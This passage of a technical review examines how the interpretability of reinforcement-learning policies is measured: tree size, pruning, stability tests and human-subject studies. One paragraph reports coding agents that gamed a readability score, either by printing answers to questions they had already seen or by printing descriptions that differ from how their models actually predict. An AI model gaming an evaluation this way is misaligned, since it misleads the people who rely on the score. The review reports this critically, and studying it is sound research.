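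The table also shows that such measures can mislead. The version in the last row has the best score on every count, yet Emunds and colleagues consider it less interpretable than the version above it, because a learned network makes the final choice whenever several skills qualify. The counts improve because part of the decision has moved into that network, which they don't measure.

### Verification time as a third measure

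Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that software could verify, and verification time is another candidate measure of readability. A verifier takes a region of states and a set of actions and searches the region for a state in which the policy would choose one of those actions. An engineer might use it to check whether a lunar lander can ever leave its main engine off when it is low and falling fast. The policy passes if the verifier proves that no such state exists.

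Kohler and colleagues timed this kind of proof on randomly generated queries and found that verification time grew roughly exponentially as networks became larger and slower. They present this agreement as further support for using size and speed as measures of interpretability. But they could make the comparison only for ReLU networks, so it doesn't show that verification time would rank trees against networks in the same way. All three measures also depend largely on the number of units in the network, so some agreement was to be expected. Each extra unit in a ReLU network takes up memory, adds operations and gives the verifier another on-or-off case to consider.

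### How much of a tree can go

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) measured readability by the number of leaves in a tree and looked for the point at which cutting more of them ruins the policy. They used the method behind INTERPRETER to distil networks for ten tasks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves. They then pruned the trees by limiting their depth, removing splits below nodes where one action already dominated, or removing the nodes that the policy visited least. After each cut, they merged neighbouring leaves with the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing the policy.

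The third method also reruns the policy after each batch of cuts. Suppose the original tree has a return of 200, and the designer allows a 5% loss per step and requires the final tree to keep at least 80% of the original return. Each batch may lower the return by at most 10 points relative to the previous tree, and the return may never fall below 160. If a batch fails the test, the algorithm halves it and tries again, until it isolates the nodes that the policy needs. This check matters because a rarely visited node can be vital, such as a cart-pole branch that handles a pole about to tilt past 12 degrees. The method did better than the other two on most tasks.

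On most tasks the return declined gradually and then, past a certain size, collapsed. The cart-pole tree went from eight leaves to six with no loss, which still leaves it two leaves larger than Vos and Verwer's. The results for Lunar Lander with continuous controls are less orderly:

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 | 83.2% |
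| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

After pruning removed 97% of its leaves, the tree kept 87% of its original return. Its return was also much higher with 32 leaves than with 121. Part of the dip may be noise, since the standard deviations in these rows range from 91 to 158, but an engineer who stopped pruning at the first large drop in return would have kept a larger tree that performed worse than one pruned further.

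These curves have two limitations. On the hardest robot tasks, distillation had already lost much of the network's return before pruning began. The full trees earned 56% of that return on HalfCheetah and 46% on Walker2d. Pruning by usage also tends to delete branches for situations that never came up in the test episodes, which may include the emergencies that matter most to a safety inspector.

### Measuring what single neurons do

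A network of any useful size scores badly on the measures described so far. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) instead measures whether each neuron in a small network has a distinct function. If a neuron does, an engineer can tell what the robot is doing by watching that neuron.

They run the policy, record one neuron's output in every state, and fit a decision tree that predicts this output from named quantities such as joint angles. Each path through the tree describes a situation, for example a pendulum that hangs down on the left and is swinging clockwise. From these paths they calculate three scores:

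- **Response variance** is how much the neuron's output varies within a single situation. Lower is better.
- **The mutual information gap** is how much more the most informative neuron reveals about a situation than the runner-up does.
- **Modularity** is how far each neuron carries information about one situation only.

In simplified form, the gap for one situation is

gap = (I₁ − I₂) / H,

where H is the uncertainty about whether the robot is in that situation, and I₁ and I₂ are the amounts by which the best and second-best neurons reduce it. If the robot is in the situation half of the time, H is 1 bit. A best neuron worth 0.8 bits and a runner-up worth 0.3 bits then give a gap of 0.5. The full formula also corrects for overlap between situations, since "moving fast" and "moving forward" often occur together.

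Wang and colleagues compared six compact architectures on a pendulum, on HalfCheetah and on steering a car from camera images. The neural circuit policy came out best overall, with a gap of 0.39 in the driving task compared with 0.14 to 0.20 for the others. In its HalfCheetah version, one neuron's activity followed the phases of the gait. Another's peaked when the robot was about to trip or flip forward, so that neuron could be useful as an alarm.

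To check the scores, Wang and colleagues correlated them with the size of the extracted trees and the number of new concepts those trees contain. The mutual information gap had the highest rank correlations, at 0.42 to 0.51 on the pendulum and HalfCheetah and 0.66 to 0.77 on driving. Modularity's correlations never exceeded 0.31. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more disentangled neurons are easier for humans to interpret, and that the agreement improves as tasks get harder.

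Neither conclusion is secure. No human readers took part, and both measures in the correlation come from the same trees, so some of the agreement could arise from how the trees were built. The driving figures compare only six networks, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The scores may still be useful for choosing between networks when the policy will remain a network. But they describe what individual neurons respond to, which isn't enough for a reader to calculate the next action.

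### What size and speed miss

Most obviously, these measures ignore what the inputs mean. The Ms. Pac-Man tree that tests "feature 13" would have the same number of leaves, and run just as fast, if its inputs were the distances to the nearest ghosts. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that their own measure has this problem, since people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if its attributes are easier to understand.

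Short programs can also be deliberately unreadable. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) print two C programs that list the subsets of a set. The clear one takes 13 lines. The other, which won a contest for obscure code, takes four, and hardly anyone could say what it does. A size limit would favour the shorter program. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and judge a simple policy to be complex, because useless code inflates its size. Shahnazari and colleagues' seven tests for Mountain Car reduce to one, so the original count reflects untidy output from the search more than it reflects the policy.

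A count also depends on how much each name stands for. NEXUS keeps to four conditions partly by using names such as "enemy closeby", which must stand for some distance threshold. Names like this make a program shorter but give the reader more to learn. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that newly defined concepts affected people's performance more than repeated terms did. An earlier account of the same experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reports that each added concept took people roughly five to eight seconds longer. A measure that gives every symbol equal weight does not distinguish new concepts from repeated terms.

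Size and speed do not measure stability in any of its senses. The switching policy u = ±2x₁ is small and fast, but its coefficient jumps between 2 and −2. Trees can also make the control rough, because they replace a smooth force with a few fixed levels. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore reports tree depth and leaf count separately from two measures of behaviour, which are how far the pole strays from upright and how often the force changes direction. Two trees with the same number of leaves could differ greatly on both measures.

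Finally, a person can carry out a calculation without learning anything from it. In a study by Slack and colleagues, participants worked out a small network's output correctly 60% of the time, which is better than chance. But when one input changed slightly and they had to predict the new output without redoing the arithmetic, they did no better than chance. Computing time measures how much work the calculation takes, whereas an engineer who wants to anticipate how a robot will behave is usually trying to predict its output without doing the calculation.

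### Language models as readers

Some researchers have tried to measure understanding more directly by giving the policy to a language model. Bashir and colleagues' LINT score uses one model to describe a program in ordinary language, without programming terms or line-by-line instructions, and another to rebuild the program from that description. The score is how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original in the best of five attempts.

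The rebuilt versions of ten ordinary C programs always worked, but those of the contest entries never did. Bashir and colleagues also tested 20 computer-written policies for MicroRTS, a small strategy game. The rebuilt policies matched 94.5% of the originals' actions. Agreement fell to 86.6% when the researchers added 10 useless lines to each policy, and to 73.2% when they added 23. A different policy picked at random from the same set matched 73.3%, so by then the descriptions contained almost no information specific to the policy they described.

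The C programs give better evidence that the score measures more than program size, because unreadable C code can be shorter than readable code. In the strategy game, the obfuscated policies were longer, so counting lines would have produced the same ranking. Bashir and colleagues also warn against training policies to maximise the score, and note that a language model may know much more about strategy games than the beginner meant to learn from the program.

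Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, show that using an algorithm to maximise a score of this kind can go wrong. They work with models that predict numbers from tables of data rather than with policies. A language model is given only the printed description of a fitted model and answers up to 200 questions about it, such as what it predicts for a given input or which input would produce a given output. Unlike tree depth, the score applies to every family of model. Ordinary linear regression passed 69% of the questions held back for the final test, and a strong black-box predictor passed 17%.

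Coding agents then designed new models to score well on both accuracy and readability. Some designs inflated their scores by printing the answers to questions the agents had already seen. Others print a description that only approximates how the model works. For example, one successful model prints a simple linear slope for each input but uses a more precise formula to make predictions. A reader can easily simulate the description without reproducing the model's exact predictions, so a policy scored this way would need a separate test of fidelity. Singh and colleagues also say it is unclear how well their score reflects readability for people.

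A language model may be able to predict another model's outputs without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models, called simulators, predict the outputs of text classifiers. They chose the test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which means a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 when they were given only the task and the category names. Adding explanations usually changed the predictions very little. Hiding the category names forced the simulators to use the explanations, but the highest-scoring "explanation" merely revealed the hidden names.

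The same shortcut is available in cart-pole, where a language model could predict most of a good policy's actions without reading the policy, using only the general principle that the cart should usually move towards the side on which the pole leans. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases that the model being explained gets wrong, since those reveal how it differs from other models. For a policy, the equivalent would be states where competent policies disagree, as the leaderboard rule and Shahnazari and colleagues' rule sometimes do when the pole leans right but is swinging back. A simulator given the right rule should predict the policy's actions correctly in these states, and its accuracy there should be compared with that of a simulator given no rule.

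## Tests of whether explanations survive small changes

A policy can be small and fast to compute and still get very different explanations in two almost identical states. In a perturbation test for this problem, the researcher changes the input slightly, recomputes the explanation, and divides the size of the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input. The method comes from work on classifiers, and most of the tests on policies concern feature attributions.

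### Self-explaining networks and post-hoc methods

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added faint noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The network's confidence in its answer changed by at most 0.0001, but the heat maps from post-hoc methods changed considerably.

They then searched near each input for the largest ratio, and compared self-explaining networks with seven post-hoc methods. These included SHAP and LIME, which fits a small linear model to a network's outputs around one input. The self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable.

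The test worked against the self-explaining networks because it could follow gradients to their worst nearby input. For the other methods it had to search by trial, with 200 evaluations each and only 40 for LIME, so it probably missed some of their bad cases. The test also worked against LIME and SHAP, which estimated each explanation from just 100 random samples. Two runs on the same input would differ a little, and dividing that difference by a tiny change in the input makes random variation look like instability. The experiments were all in supervised learning, so they aren't direct evidence about policies.

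### XRL-Bench

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) brought such tests to reinforcement learning in *XRL-Bench*. They trained agents for six games: cart-pole, Lunar Lander, Flappy Bird, Dunk City Dynasty (a basketball game from their employer, NetEase, with 520 inputs and 52 actions), and Breakout and Pong from screen images.

They compared seven attribution methods. Three use gradients. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual state, GradientSHAP combines this idea with Shapley values, and DeepSHAP passes the output back through the network's layers. Another three change the inputs and observe the effect: perturbation saliency, SARFA (which concentrates on effects specific to the chosen action) and a version of LIME. The team developed the seventh, TabularSHAP, which fits an ensemble of decision trees to the agent's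 recorded actions and computes Shapley values for the trees.

The stability score is the largest value, over nearby states s′, of

‖(E(s) − E(s′)) / E(s)‖ / ‖(s − s′) / s‖,

where the divisions inside the bars are feature by feature and a small minimum keeps the denominator above zero. If a 1% change in an input changes its attribution by 5%, the ratio is 5, and lower is better. Using percentages means that a switch from metres to centimetres no longer matters. But percentages behave badly near zero. An attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 has changed by 200%, although it is negligible both times. Cart-pole's measurements stay close to zero while the agent balances the pole, which may be part of the reason its scores are so high.

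| Method | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | Cart-pole | Flappy Bird | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 1.26 | 2.62 | 21.1 | 7.4 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 2.80 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.42 | 3.13 | 18.5 | 10.7 | 0.66 | 5.49 |
| TabularSHAP | 1.02 | 2.65 | 30.7 | 11.4 | – | – |
| SARFA | 1.07 | 6.41 | 54.2 | 10.4 | 0.65 | 2.29 |
| Perturbation saliency | 1.36 | 4.88 | 54.7 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 3.57 |
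| TabularLIME | 1.90 | 2.87 | 34.1 | 14.7 | – | – |

Xiong and colleagues rank DeepSHAP first, followed by integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, and call the stability of the perturbation-based methods unsatisfactory, but their results vary by game. GradientSHAP comes last in both image games, and SARFA, a perturbation-based method, comes second in the basketball game. Cart-pole is the only game in which every gradient-based method beats every perturbation-based one. The paper reports no measure of variation, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

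*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls gradient-based attributions "intrinsically fragile". The two findings may be compatible, because integrated gradients and GradientSHAP don't rely on the gradient at a single point. Xiong and colleagues suggest that integrating the gradients smooths the result.

XRL-Bench scores fidelity in two ways. The first sets features to zero and counts how often the agent's action stays the same. The action should usually change when important features are zeroed and stay the same when unimportant ones are. The second adds a little noise to the important or unimportant features and measures how much the network's output changes. TabularSHAP had the best result in seven of eight comparisons of the first kind but was only average on the second. Hiding a feature by setting it to zero is questionable in cart-pole, where a tilt of zero means the pole is upright.

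### Later comparisons

A year after XRL-Bench, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* still listed the lack of standard benchmarks among the field's limitations. The closest thing to a successor on stability is an experiment by Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. They introduced VisionMask, a network that learns to highlight the parts of the screen behind each action, and compared it with five other methods in six visual environments. These are the results for Super Mario Bros:

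| Method | Same action from highlighted parts alone | Instability (lower is better) | Sparseness of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 80.5% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Perturbation saliency | 16.9% | 20.8 | 63.3 |
| VisionMask | 95.9% | 38.0 | 82.3 |
| Explainer | 92.2% | 38.1 | 81.2 |
| SARFA | 16.9% | 68.7 | 65.5 |
| LIME | 78.7% | 69.4 | 98.3 |

RISE, which covers the image with random masks and records the effect, was the most stable method in all six environments. This doesn't fit the idea that perturbation-based methods are the unstable ones. But RISE's maps are almost uniform, and Zuo and colleagues say the maps contain little information. They also point out that RISE has an advantage because it disturbs the image in the same way as the stability test.

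The measure favours maps with small values because it divides the absolute change in the explanation by the change in the input. An explainer could improve its score a hundredfold by dividing all its attributions by 100. XRL-Bench's percentages avoid this problem. RISE's ranking of pixels still gave the best result in Super Mario Bros on a test that removes the most important pixels first.

### ORCAID's oblique rules

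Readable rules need a different kind of test because they are both the policy and its explanation. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues designed ORCAID to distil networks that output continuous actions, such as torques, into oblique rules, whose conditions use weighted sums of inputs.

ORCAID runs the network, clusters the states it visits and samples new states around the cluster centres, so that frequently visited states don't dominate. It divides the state space by trying random boundaries through sampled states and improving the best one with an evolutionary search. It then fits a linear rule for each action in each region, removes inputs that hardly matter, and merges neighbouring regions if one rule fits both almost as well as two. Finally, the surrogate acts in the environment, and ORCAID retrains it on states where its actions differ greatly from the network's.

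The table shows the share of the network's return that each surrogate kept, with the surrogate's size in brackets. Cubist is an older method that combines single-input tests with linear rules.

| Task | ORCAID | Ordinary tree | Cubist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% (24) | 99% (185) | 97% (49) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 93% (1,625) | 95% (250) |
| Lunar Lander | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) | 88% (1,161) |
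| Hopper | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) | 86% (850) |
| HalfCheetah | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) | 85% (7,500) |

The sizes exaggerate ORCAID's advantage over trees because the formula counts every input at every leaf of a tree. ORCAID still does well on the intermediate tasks, but on HalfCheetah its "rules" contain thousands of numbers.

Six language models answered 15 questions about each surrogate, the first of which was about robustness. ORCAID's robustness score averaged 3.7 out of 5 on Mountain Car and 3.5 on Pendulum, while ordinary trees averaged 2.0 and 2.2. In a separate comparison with Cubist on Pendulum, ORCAID scored 4.2. The language models saw two surrogates at a time, so a score may depend partly on the other surrogate.

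Nobody perturbed an input to get these scores, but the paper prints one set of Pendulum rules in full, so a reader can do it by hand. With inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, two of its four regions have the rules

u = −4.94x − 4.66y + 6.07 if 0.19x + 0.41y + 0.89ω ≥ 0.87,

u = −1.11x − 1.04y − 1.41ω + 3.47 otherwise,

where x and y give the pendulum's position and ω its angular velocity. Take x = 1 and y = 0.5, which should mean that the pendulum is upright. Raising ω from 0.53 to 0.54 switches the policy from the second rule to the first. The torque goes from 1.09 to −1.20, more than half of the available range, the coefficient of x more than quadruples, and ω drops out of the formula.

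The rubric doesn't specify whether judges should score the active rule or the whole list of four regions. If the explanation is the active rule, a score of 3.5 seems too high for states near this boundary. If it is the whole list, nothing has changed and the rules deserve a 5.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also tested the policies themselves. They mirrored a rule so that it applied when a swimming robot was bent the opposite way, then made the network follow it in that position. In all nine runs on this task, at least one mirrored rule increased the return, by up to 2.5%. The networks evidently hadn't learned to handle mirror-image situations equally well, and the readable rules helped to reveal this.

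### A readable tree with erratic returns

A policy's behaviour can change sharply while its printed form stays the same. In the bachelor's thesis *Decision Trees vs. Ensembles in Regression-Based Offline RL* (Delft University of Technology), Polenciuc (2025) found this in trees that learn from recorded episodes. The trees predict an action from the state, the time step and a target return, which is the reward the agent should still collect. The user sets the target at the start, and each reward reduces it.

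Polenciuc varied the target for a one-legged hopping robot. These are the normalised returns:

| Seed | Target 0.85 | Target 0.90 | Target 0.95 | Target 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.6 | 73.7 | 79.2 | 110.3 |
| 1 | 13.6 | 73.7 | 79.2 | 110.3 |
| 2 | 33.2 | 60.4 | 89.3 | 60.6 |
| 3 | 97.8 | 88.9 | 31.0 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 58.6 | 113.5 | 101.6 | 79.1 |

With seed 4, lowering the target from 0.90 to 0.85 nearly halves the return. With seed 3, a higher target leads to a much lower return. The thesis's headline scores don't show this variation because they use the best target for each seed. Among these four targets, choosing the best one for each seed gives an average of about 104, while no single target averages more than 82. Seeds 0 and 1 have identical results, so there may be only four independent runs.

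The tree in this test was up to 30 levels deep, with no limit on the number of leaves, so nobody could have read it in full. Polenciuc argues that even shallow trees can become opaque when the target influences their behaviour, but doesn't measure this in the thesis. Trees with at most five levels or 32 leaves averaged 10.7 points across nine datasets, compared with 76.8 for a large ensemble of trees.

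The mechanism doesn't depend on size, however. The policy can take different actions in the same physical state if the remaining target differs, so an auditor needs the history of rewards as well as the sensor readings. If the policy has a readable form, the auditor can trace each decision, but a small change in the user's request may still have a large effect.

### When an explanation ought to change

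The main objection to stability tests is that an explanation can be stable and wrong. An explainer that always attributed every action entirely to the pole's angle would get a perfect score on every attribution test described here. It would also get the maximum score of 1 on the measure in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, which averages how far an explanation drifts under random noise.

XRL-Bench contains a less artificial case. DeepSHAP was clearly the most stable method on Flappy Bird, but setting the features it called important to zero left 54% of the agent's actions unchanged on average, while doing the same to the "unimportant" ones left only 47% unchanged. By that test, the "unimportant" features mattered more. In the noise test, the important features did matter more, so the first result may be partly due to setting features to zero.

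Explanations should also change when the policy's reasons do. NetEase's engineers had a fighting-game bot that attacked twice before a special move, where an expert would attack once. Shapley values traced the second attack to an input that wrongly marked the special move as unavailable because of a software bug. After the engineers fixed the bug, the bot learned the expert sequence. It had originally used the special move one step after the second attack, so an explanation that barely changed between those two steps would have hidden the input's role.

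We can learn little about an agent from a saliency map that would look the same if the agent had been trained differently. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) tested for this by measuring how much saliency maps depend on the agent's learned parameters. Most of the five methods produced maps that depended on them, but one was less sensitive to the parameters of the output layer.

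The digit classifier's heat maps are still unreliable, because they changed when its output hardly did. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to separate such cases from those where the explanation changes because the network's output does, also for image classifiers. It compares explanations only for nearby inputs to which the network gives the same class and a similar score. Adding ordinary noise doesn't guarantee that the class and score stay similar. In one of the paper's examples, noise of at most 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images, so a conventional test could mistake the effects of changes in the network's output for faults in the explanation method.

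The equivalent for policies would be to compare only neighbouring states with similar actions. That would avoid penalising the Pendulum rules at the boundary above, where the torque reverses. This restriction isn't quite enough, because a policy can produce the same action in different ways. For example, the policy u = |x₁| gives 0.1 at both x₁ = −0.1 and x₁ = 0.1, although its coefficients there have opposite signs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a measure that uses the network's internal representations of the inputs, which could help tell such states apart.

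Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad, which averages heat maps over noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method but the least faithful. Integrated gradients was less stable but more faithful. Choosing a method by stability alone could therefore favor an unfaithful one. It makes more sense to check fidelity first, then use stability to choose among the methods that pass.

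A newer proposal would avoid the need to choose a stability measure. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) plan to give a language-model coding agent a faulty reinforcement learning agent and an explanation method, then score the method by the reward the repaired agent earns. They have published the design but no results. An explanation that is stable but wrong should do badly on this test, because it would send the coding agent to the wrong part of the program.

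## Studies with human readers

Researchers can also give people tests like the repair task that Rachum and colleagues plan for a coding agent. Such tests can show whether a reader can predict what the agent will do, can find out what is wrong with it, or comes to trust it. Papers often treat all three as signs of interpretability, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Someone may trust a policy because its printout looks tidy and still predict its actions no better than before. More trust without better prediction is not evidence of interpretability, and it is bad if the policy is faulty.

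*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 37 people receive explanations and 33 don't. It has separate hypotheses about trust, satisfaction, mental effort and people's ability to recognise the cause of an agent's failure. Many of the other studies separate these outcomes less carefully.

### Working out the action by hand

In the simplest test of prediction, people are given a printed policy and a state and have to work out the action. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2019) reports such a test with 15 people and three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network with simplified weights. Each participant traced all three policies for five states and rated them on seven-point scales. Participants rated the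 tree and the rule list as more usable and interpretable than the network, and worked through them faster (p < 0.0001 for all differences). But the paper doesn't report how many predictions were correct, so it doesn't show whether people read the tree and the list correctly.

The network was also an odd choice for the comparison. It had no activation functions, so it computed only weighted sums, and with two actions it reduces to a single inequality like the leaderboard rule. After the questionnaire, the researchers showed the original network to participants, who consistently said they would have given up if they had had to use it. According to the paper's appendix, that network had no activation functions or hidden layers either, so it was a linear policy over four measurements, which in theory has all four properties. Much of the difficulty probably came from the way the researchers drew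 it.

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) does report accuracy, for trees with linear leaves called ICCTs. In its study, 34 people calculated the outputs of three driving policies: an ICCT, the same kind of tree written as a paragraph of text, and a neural network. For each policy, they worked through three sets of inputs and calculated two outputs per set. People were more accurate with the tree than with the network (p < 0.05). They were also much faster with the tree or the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

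This is fairly direct evidence that people can simulate such trees more easily than networks. Each participant did only one of two driving tasks, so each comparison includes fewer than 34 people, but the pattern was similar in both tasks.

Two other results from the study suggest that people were doing arithmetic more than learning how the car drives. A picture of the traffic situation didn't make them more accurate, and practice didn't help either. They were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, perhaps because they got tired or the first questions were easier. This matters because people who can do the arithmetic may still be unable to anticipate the model, as Slack and colleagues found.

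Qian and colleagues gave 50 people a similar task as part of their work on ReShap, the distillation method. Participants saw states from Ms. Pac-Man, used a decision tree to infer the action in four of them, and then rated their trust in the tree. The researchers recorded answers, response times and ratings. They conclude that ReShap preserves human comprehension and trust, but everyone used the same tree. Without a comparison group that had another kind of policy or none, the study can't show that the tree helped.

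It is also unclear which tree the participants used, because the four questions seem to belong to a different tree from the published one. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. The published tree begins with a test on feature 13, and the worked example that follows it has no feature value above 12.

### The same policy in four formats

Most comparisons change both the policy and its presentation, but *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) kept the policy fixed. The policy was a decision tree that drives a car on a three-lane highway. The researchers recruited 231 people online and showed each person the tree in one of four formats: a tree diagram, text generated from a template, simplified and indented text, or a program of if-else statements.

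Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four short clips, chose the car's next series of actions from five options, and stated how confident they were. They answered the same questions again with the explanation available. A correct answer earned between 0.2 and 1 point, depending on confidence, and a wrong answer lost the same amount. The improvement score was the second total minus the first, so a person who changed from a very confident wrong answer (−0.8) to a very confident right one (+0.8) gained 1.6 points.

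The tree diagram worked best. In the statistical model, people who read the diagram got between 1.1 and 1.3 more of the four questions right than people who read either kind of text. On the improvement score, the tree scored 2.5 points higher than the simplified text, and the program scored 1.4 points higher than the simplified text. Everyone answered the questions twice, so some of the improvement could come from seeing the clips again, but that applies equally to all four formats.

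Participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, although it helped them less with prediction. If the researchers had relied on the questionnaire, they would have recommended the wrong format for this task. Trust didn't differ significantly between formats.

The simplified text did better relative to the tree and the program among people with little background in computer science, and one participant called the program "functionally useless". Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any experience of computer science, so the study better reflects how the public would read a policy than how engineers would.

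All four formats describe the same tree, and each gives the whole policy. They would score almost identically on the published lists of properties, apart from vague requirements such as "easy to understand". The differences in prediction therefore come from something the four properties don't capture.

### Anticipating an agent's behaviour

A supervisor rarely has time to trace a policy before every action, so it matters more whether the supervisor has learned from earlier explanations what to expect. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* proposes several ways to test this. The most obvious is to ask people to predict the agent's next action, but they may guess it easily, and researchers can't use this test for an explanation that already names the action. Researchers can also train several agents with different rewards and ask people which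 goal a particular agent is pursuing. A third option is to ask what would have to change in the state for the agent to act differently. This question is easier to answer with a tree, because readers can try out altered states in their heads.

The wording of such questions matters. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people read explanations of two agents in a simulated search and rescue mission. They judge whether each explanation is reasonable and helpful, and choose the agent's next move "according to the explanation". A fluent but false explanation could make that question easy, so the answers are informative about the agent only if researchers compare them with what it actually did next.

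Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people, 30 for each of nine studies, and showed them videos of an agent succeeding normally, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack after a safety patch. Participants had to say what the agent would probably do in a given state and whether it was trying to reach its goal, avoid a dangerous area or respond to the attack. Asking for the reason as well as the action is a better test for a safety tool, since someone could predict a turn correctly without realising that an attacker had caused it.

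*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) explains agents with graphs whose arrows show how one quantity affects another. In the strategy game MicroRTS, an arrow might show that building more barracks leads to more ranged units. In a very small study, eight experienced players of strategy games looked at a state and chose what they thought would happen a few steps later. They got eight out of eight questions right with the causal graph for that state, compared with four out of eight with SHAP values.

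This result only weakly supports Li and colleagues' argument that local Shapley values don't let people predict behaviour. Everyone worked under both conditions, with different questions, and the totals imply that each person answered one question per condition. So four people did better with the graph and none did worse. If the two explanations were equally good, all four differences would favour the same one about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory.

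Participants with SHAP values could also look back at earlier states, while those with the graph couldn't, so the explanation wasn't the only difference between the conditions. If anything, this should have helped the SHAP participants. The questions were about the course of the game, which depends on the rules and the opponent as well as the agent. An arrow from barracks to the units they produce would help a player predict the game even if it revealed nothing specific to this agent's policy.

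The graphs were also sometimes hard to read. One expert was confused by a pair of negative arrows between two unit types until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off in production.

### Finding faults

Noticing that a policy's action is wrong is a different task from predicting the action. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, using a simulated self-driving car. Thirty people directed the car through a city of seven by seven blocks, while a digital assistant suggested a direction at each junction and explained why. About 30% of the time, the assistant suggested the opposite of the best direction and gave a flawed explanation.

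The researchers compared sentences, highlighted camera images and decision trees. They counted mistakes and measured "inappropriate compliance", the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The second measure is useful because it penalises blind trust. A person who followed every suggestion would be right at about 70% of the junctions but would accept 100% of the wrong suggestions.

People made fewer mistakes with sentences than with the other formats, and they liked sentences best. But individuals didn't always do best with the format they preferred. In a second experiment, people made fewer mistakes with an assistant that chose formats based on both preference and performance than with one that considered only preference or one that chose at random.

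In the highway study, by contrast, a tree diagram was better than text, but the tasks were different. The highway participants used a description of the whole policy to predict a series of actions, while these participants had to check one suggestion at a time. A diagram may well be better for the first task and a sentence for the second.

However, the faults were artificial. The researchers trained participants to recognise irrelevant features, such as a mention of the weather, as signs of bad advice. A stray word may be easier to spot in a sentence than in a tree. The experiment also involved no learned policy. An ordinary route-planning algorithm found the best directions, and the researchers wrote all the explanations by hand. The experiment is good evidence about how people check advice but only indirect evidence about readable policies.

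An engineer's task is harder because nobody supplies a list of warning signs. The trial in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* is closer to that task, since participants have to identify which features of the agent's surroundings led to an unexpected or undesirable action. An even closer test would be to give engineers a policy with a real defect, like the cart-pole program whose "take no action" branch pushed the cart left, and measure how many find it.

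### Trust and preference

Trust ratings reflect what people have understood about a policy only if they are lower for a bad policy than for a good one. In the highway study, some participants watched the car reach the finish and others watched it crash, although the same policy was driving. Seeing the crash made people's attitude to the explanations less favourable but had no significant effect on trust or prediction. It may be reasonable not to lose trust in a policy after one crash, but the study never varied the quality of the policy, so it can't show whether anyone's trust was justified.

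Qian and colleagues describe a second task for ReShap in which people watch pairs of gameplay clips, one played by the original network and one by the surrogate, and rate how much they trust each agent's decisions. They report ratings of the tree but no results from this task. The task would mostly measure how well each agent seems to play, since viewers can judge a clip without reading the tree. Adding a third clip of a bad surrogate, such as the linear regression for the Ms. Pac-Man DQN, would make the task more useful, because researchers could then check whether people who had read the surrogates were better at telling which ones to distrust.

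In the MicroRTS study, the experts gave the causal graphs average trust scores above 4 out of 5. These scores are more informative than usual because the same people also predicted the game correctly, but eight participants are too few to establish a causal link between trust and correct prediction.

Clinicians have also evaluated a readable policy, though only by stating a preference. INTERPOLE infers a decision-maker's policy from records of past decisions. Its developers applied it to 1,737 patients' records from an Alzheimer's disease study, where the decision was whether to order an MRI scan. The method estimates how the doctor's beliefs about a patient shift between normal functioning, mild impairment and dementia, and draws boundaries that show which beliefs lead to a scan.

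Nine clinicians from four countries compared these descriptions with alternatives. All nine preferred the estimated beliefs to a plain history of tests and results. Seven preferred the boundaries to a reward function, the more common way to describe a decision-maker's goals. If clinicians had no preference between the two, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time.

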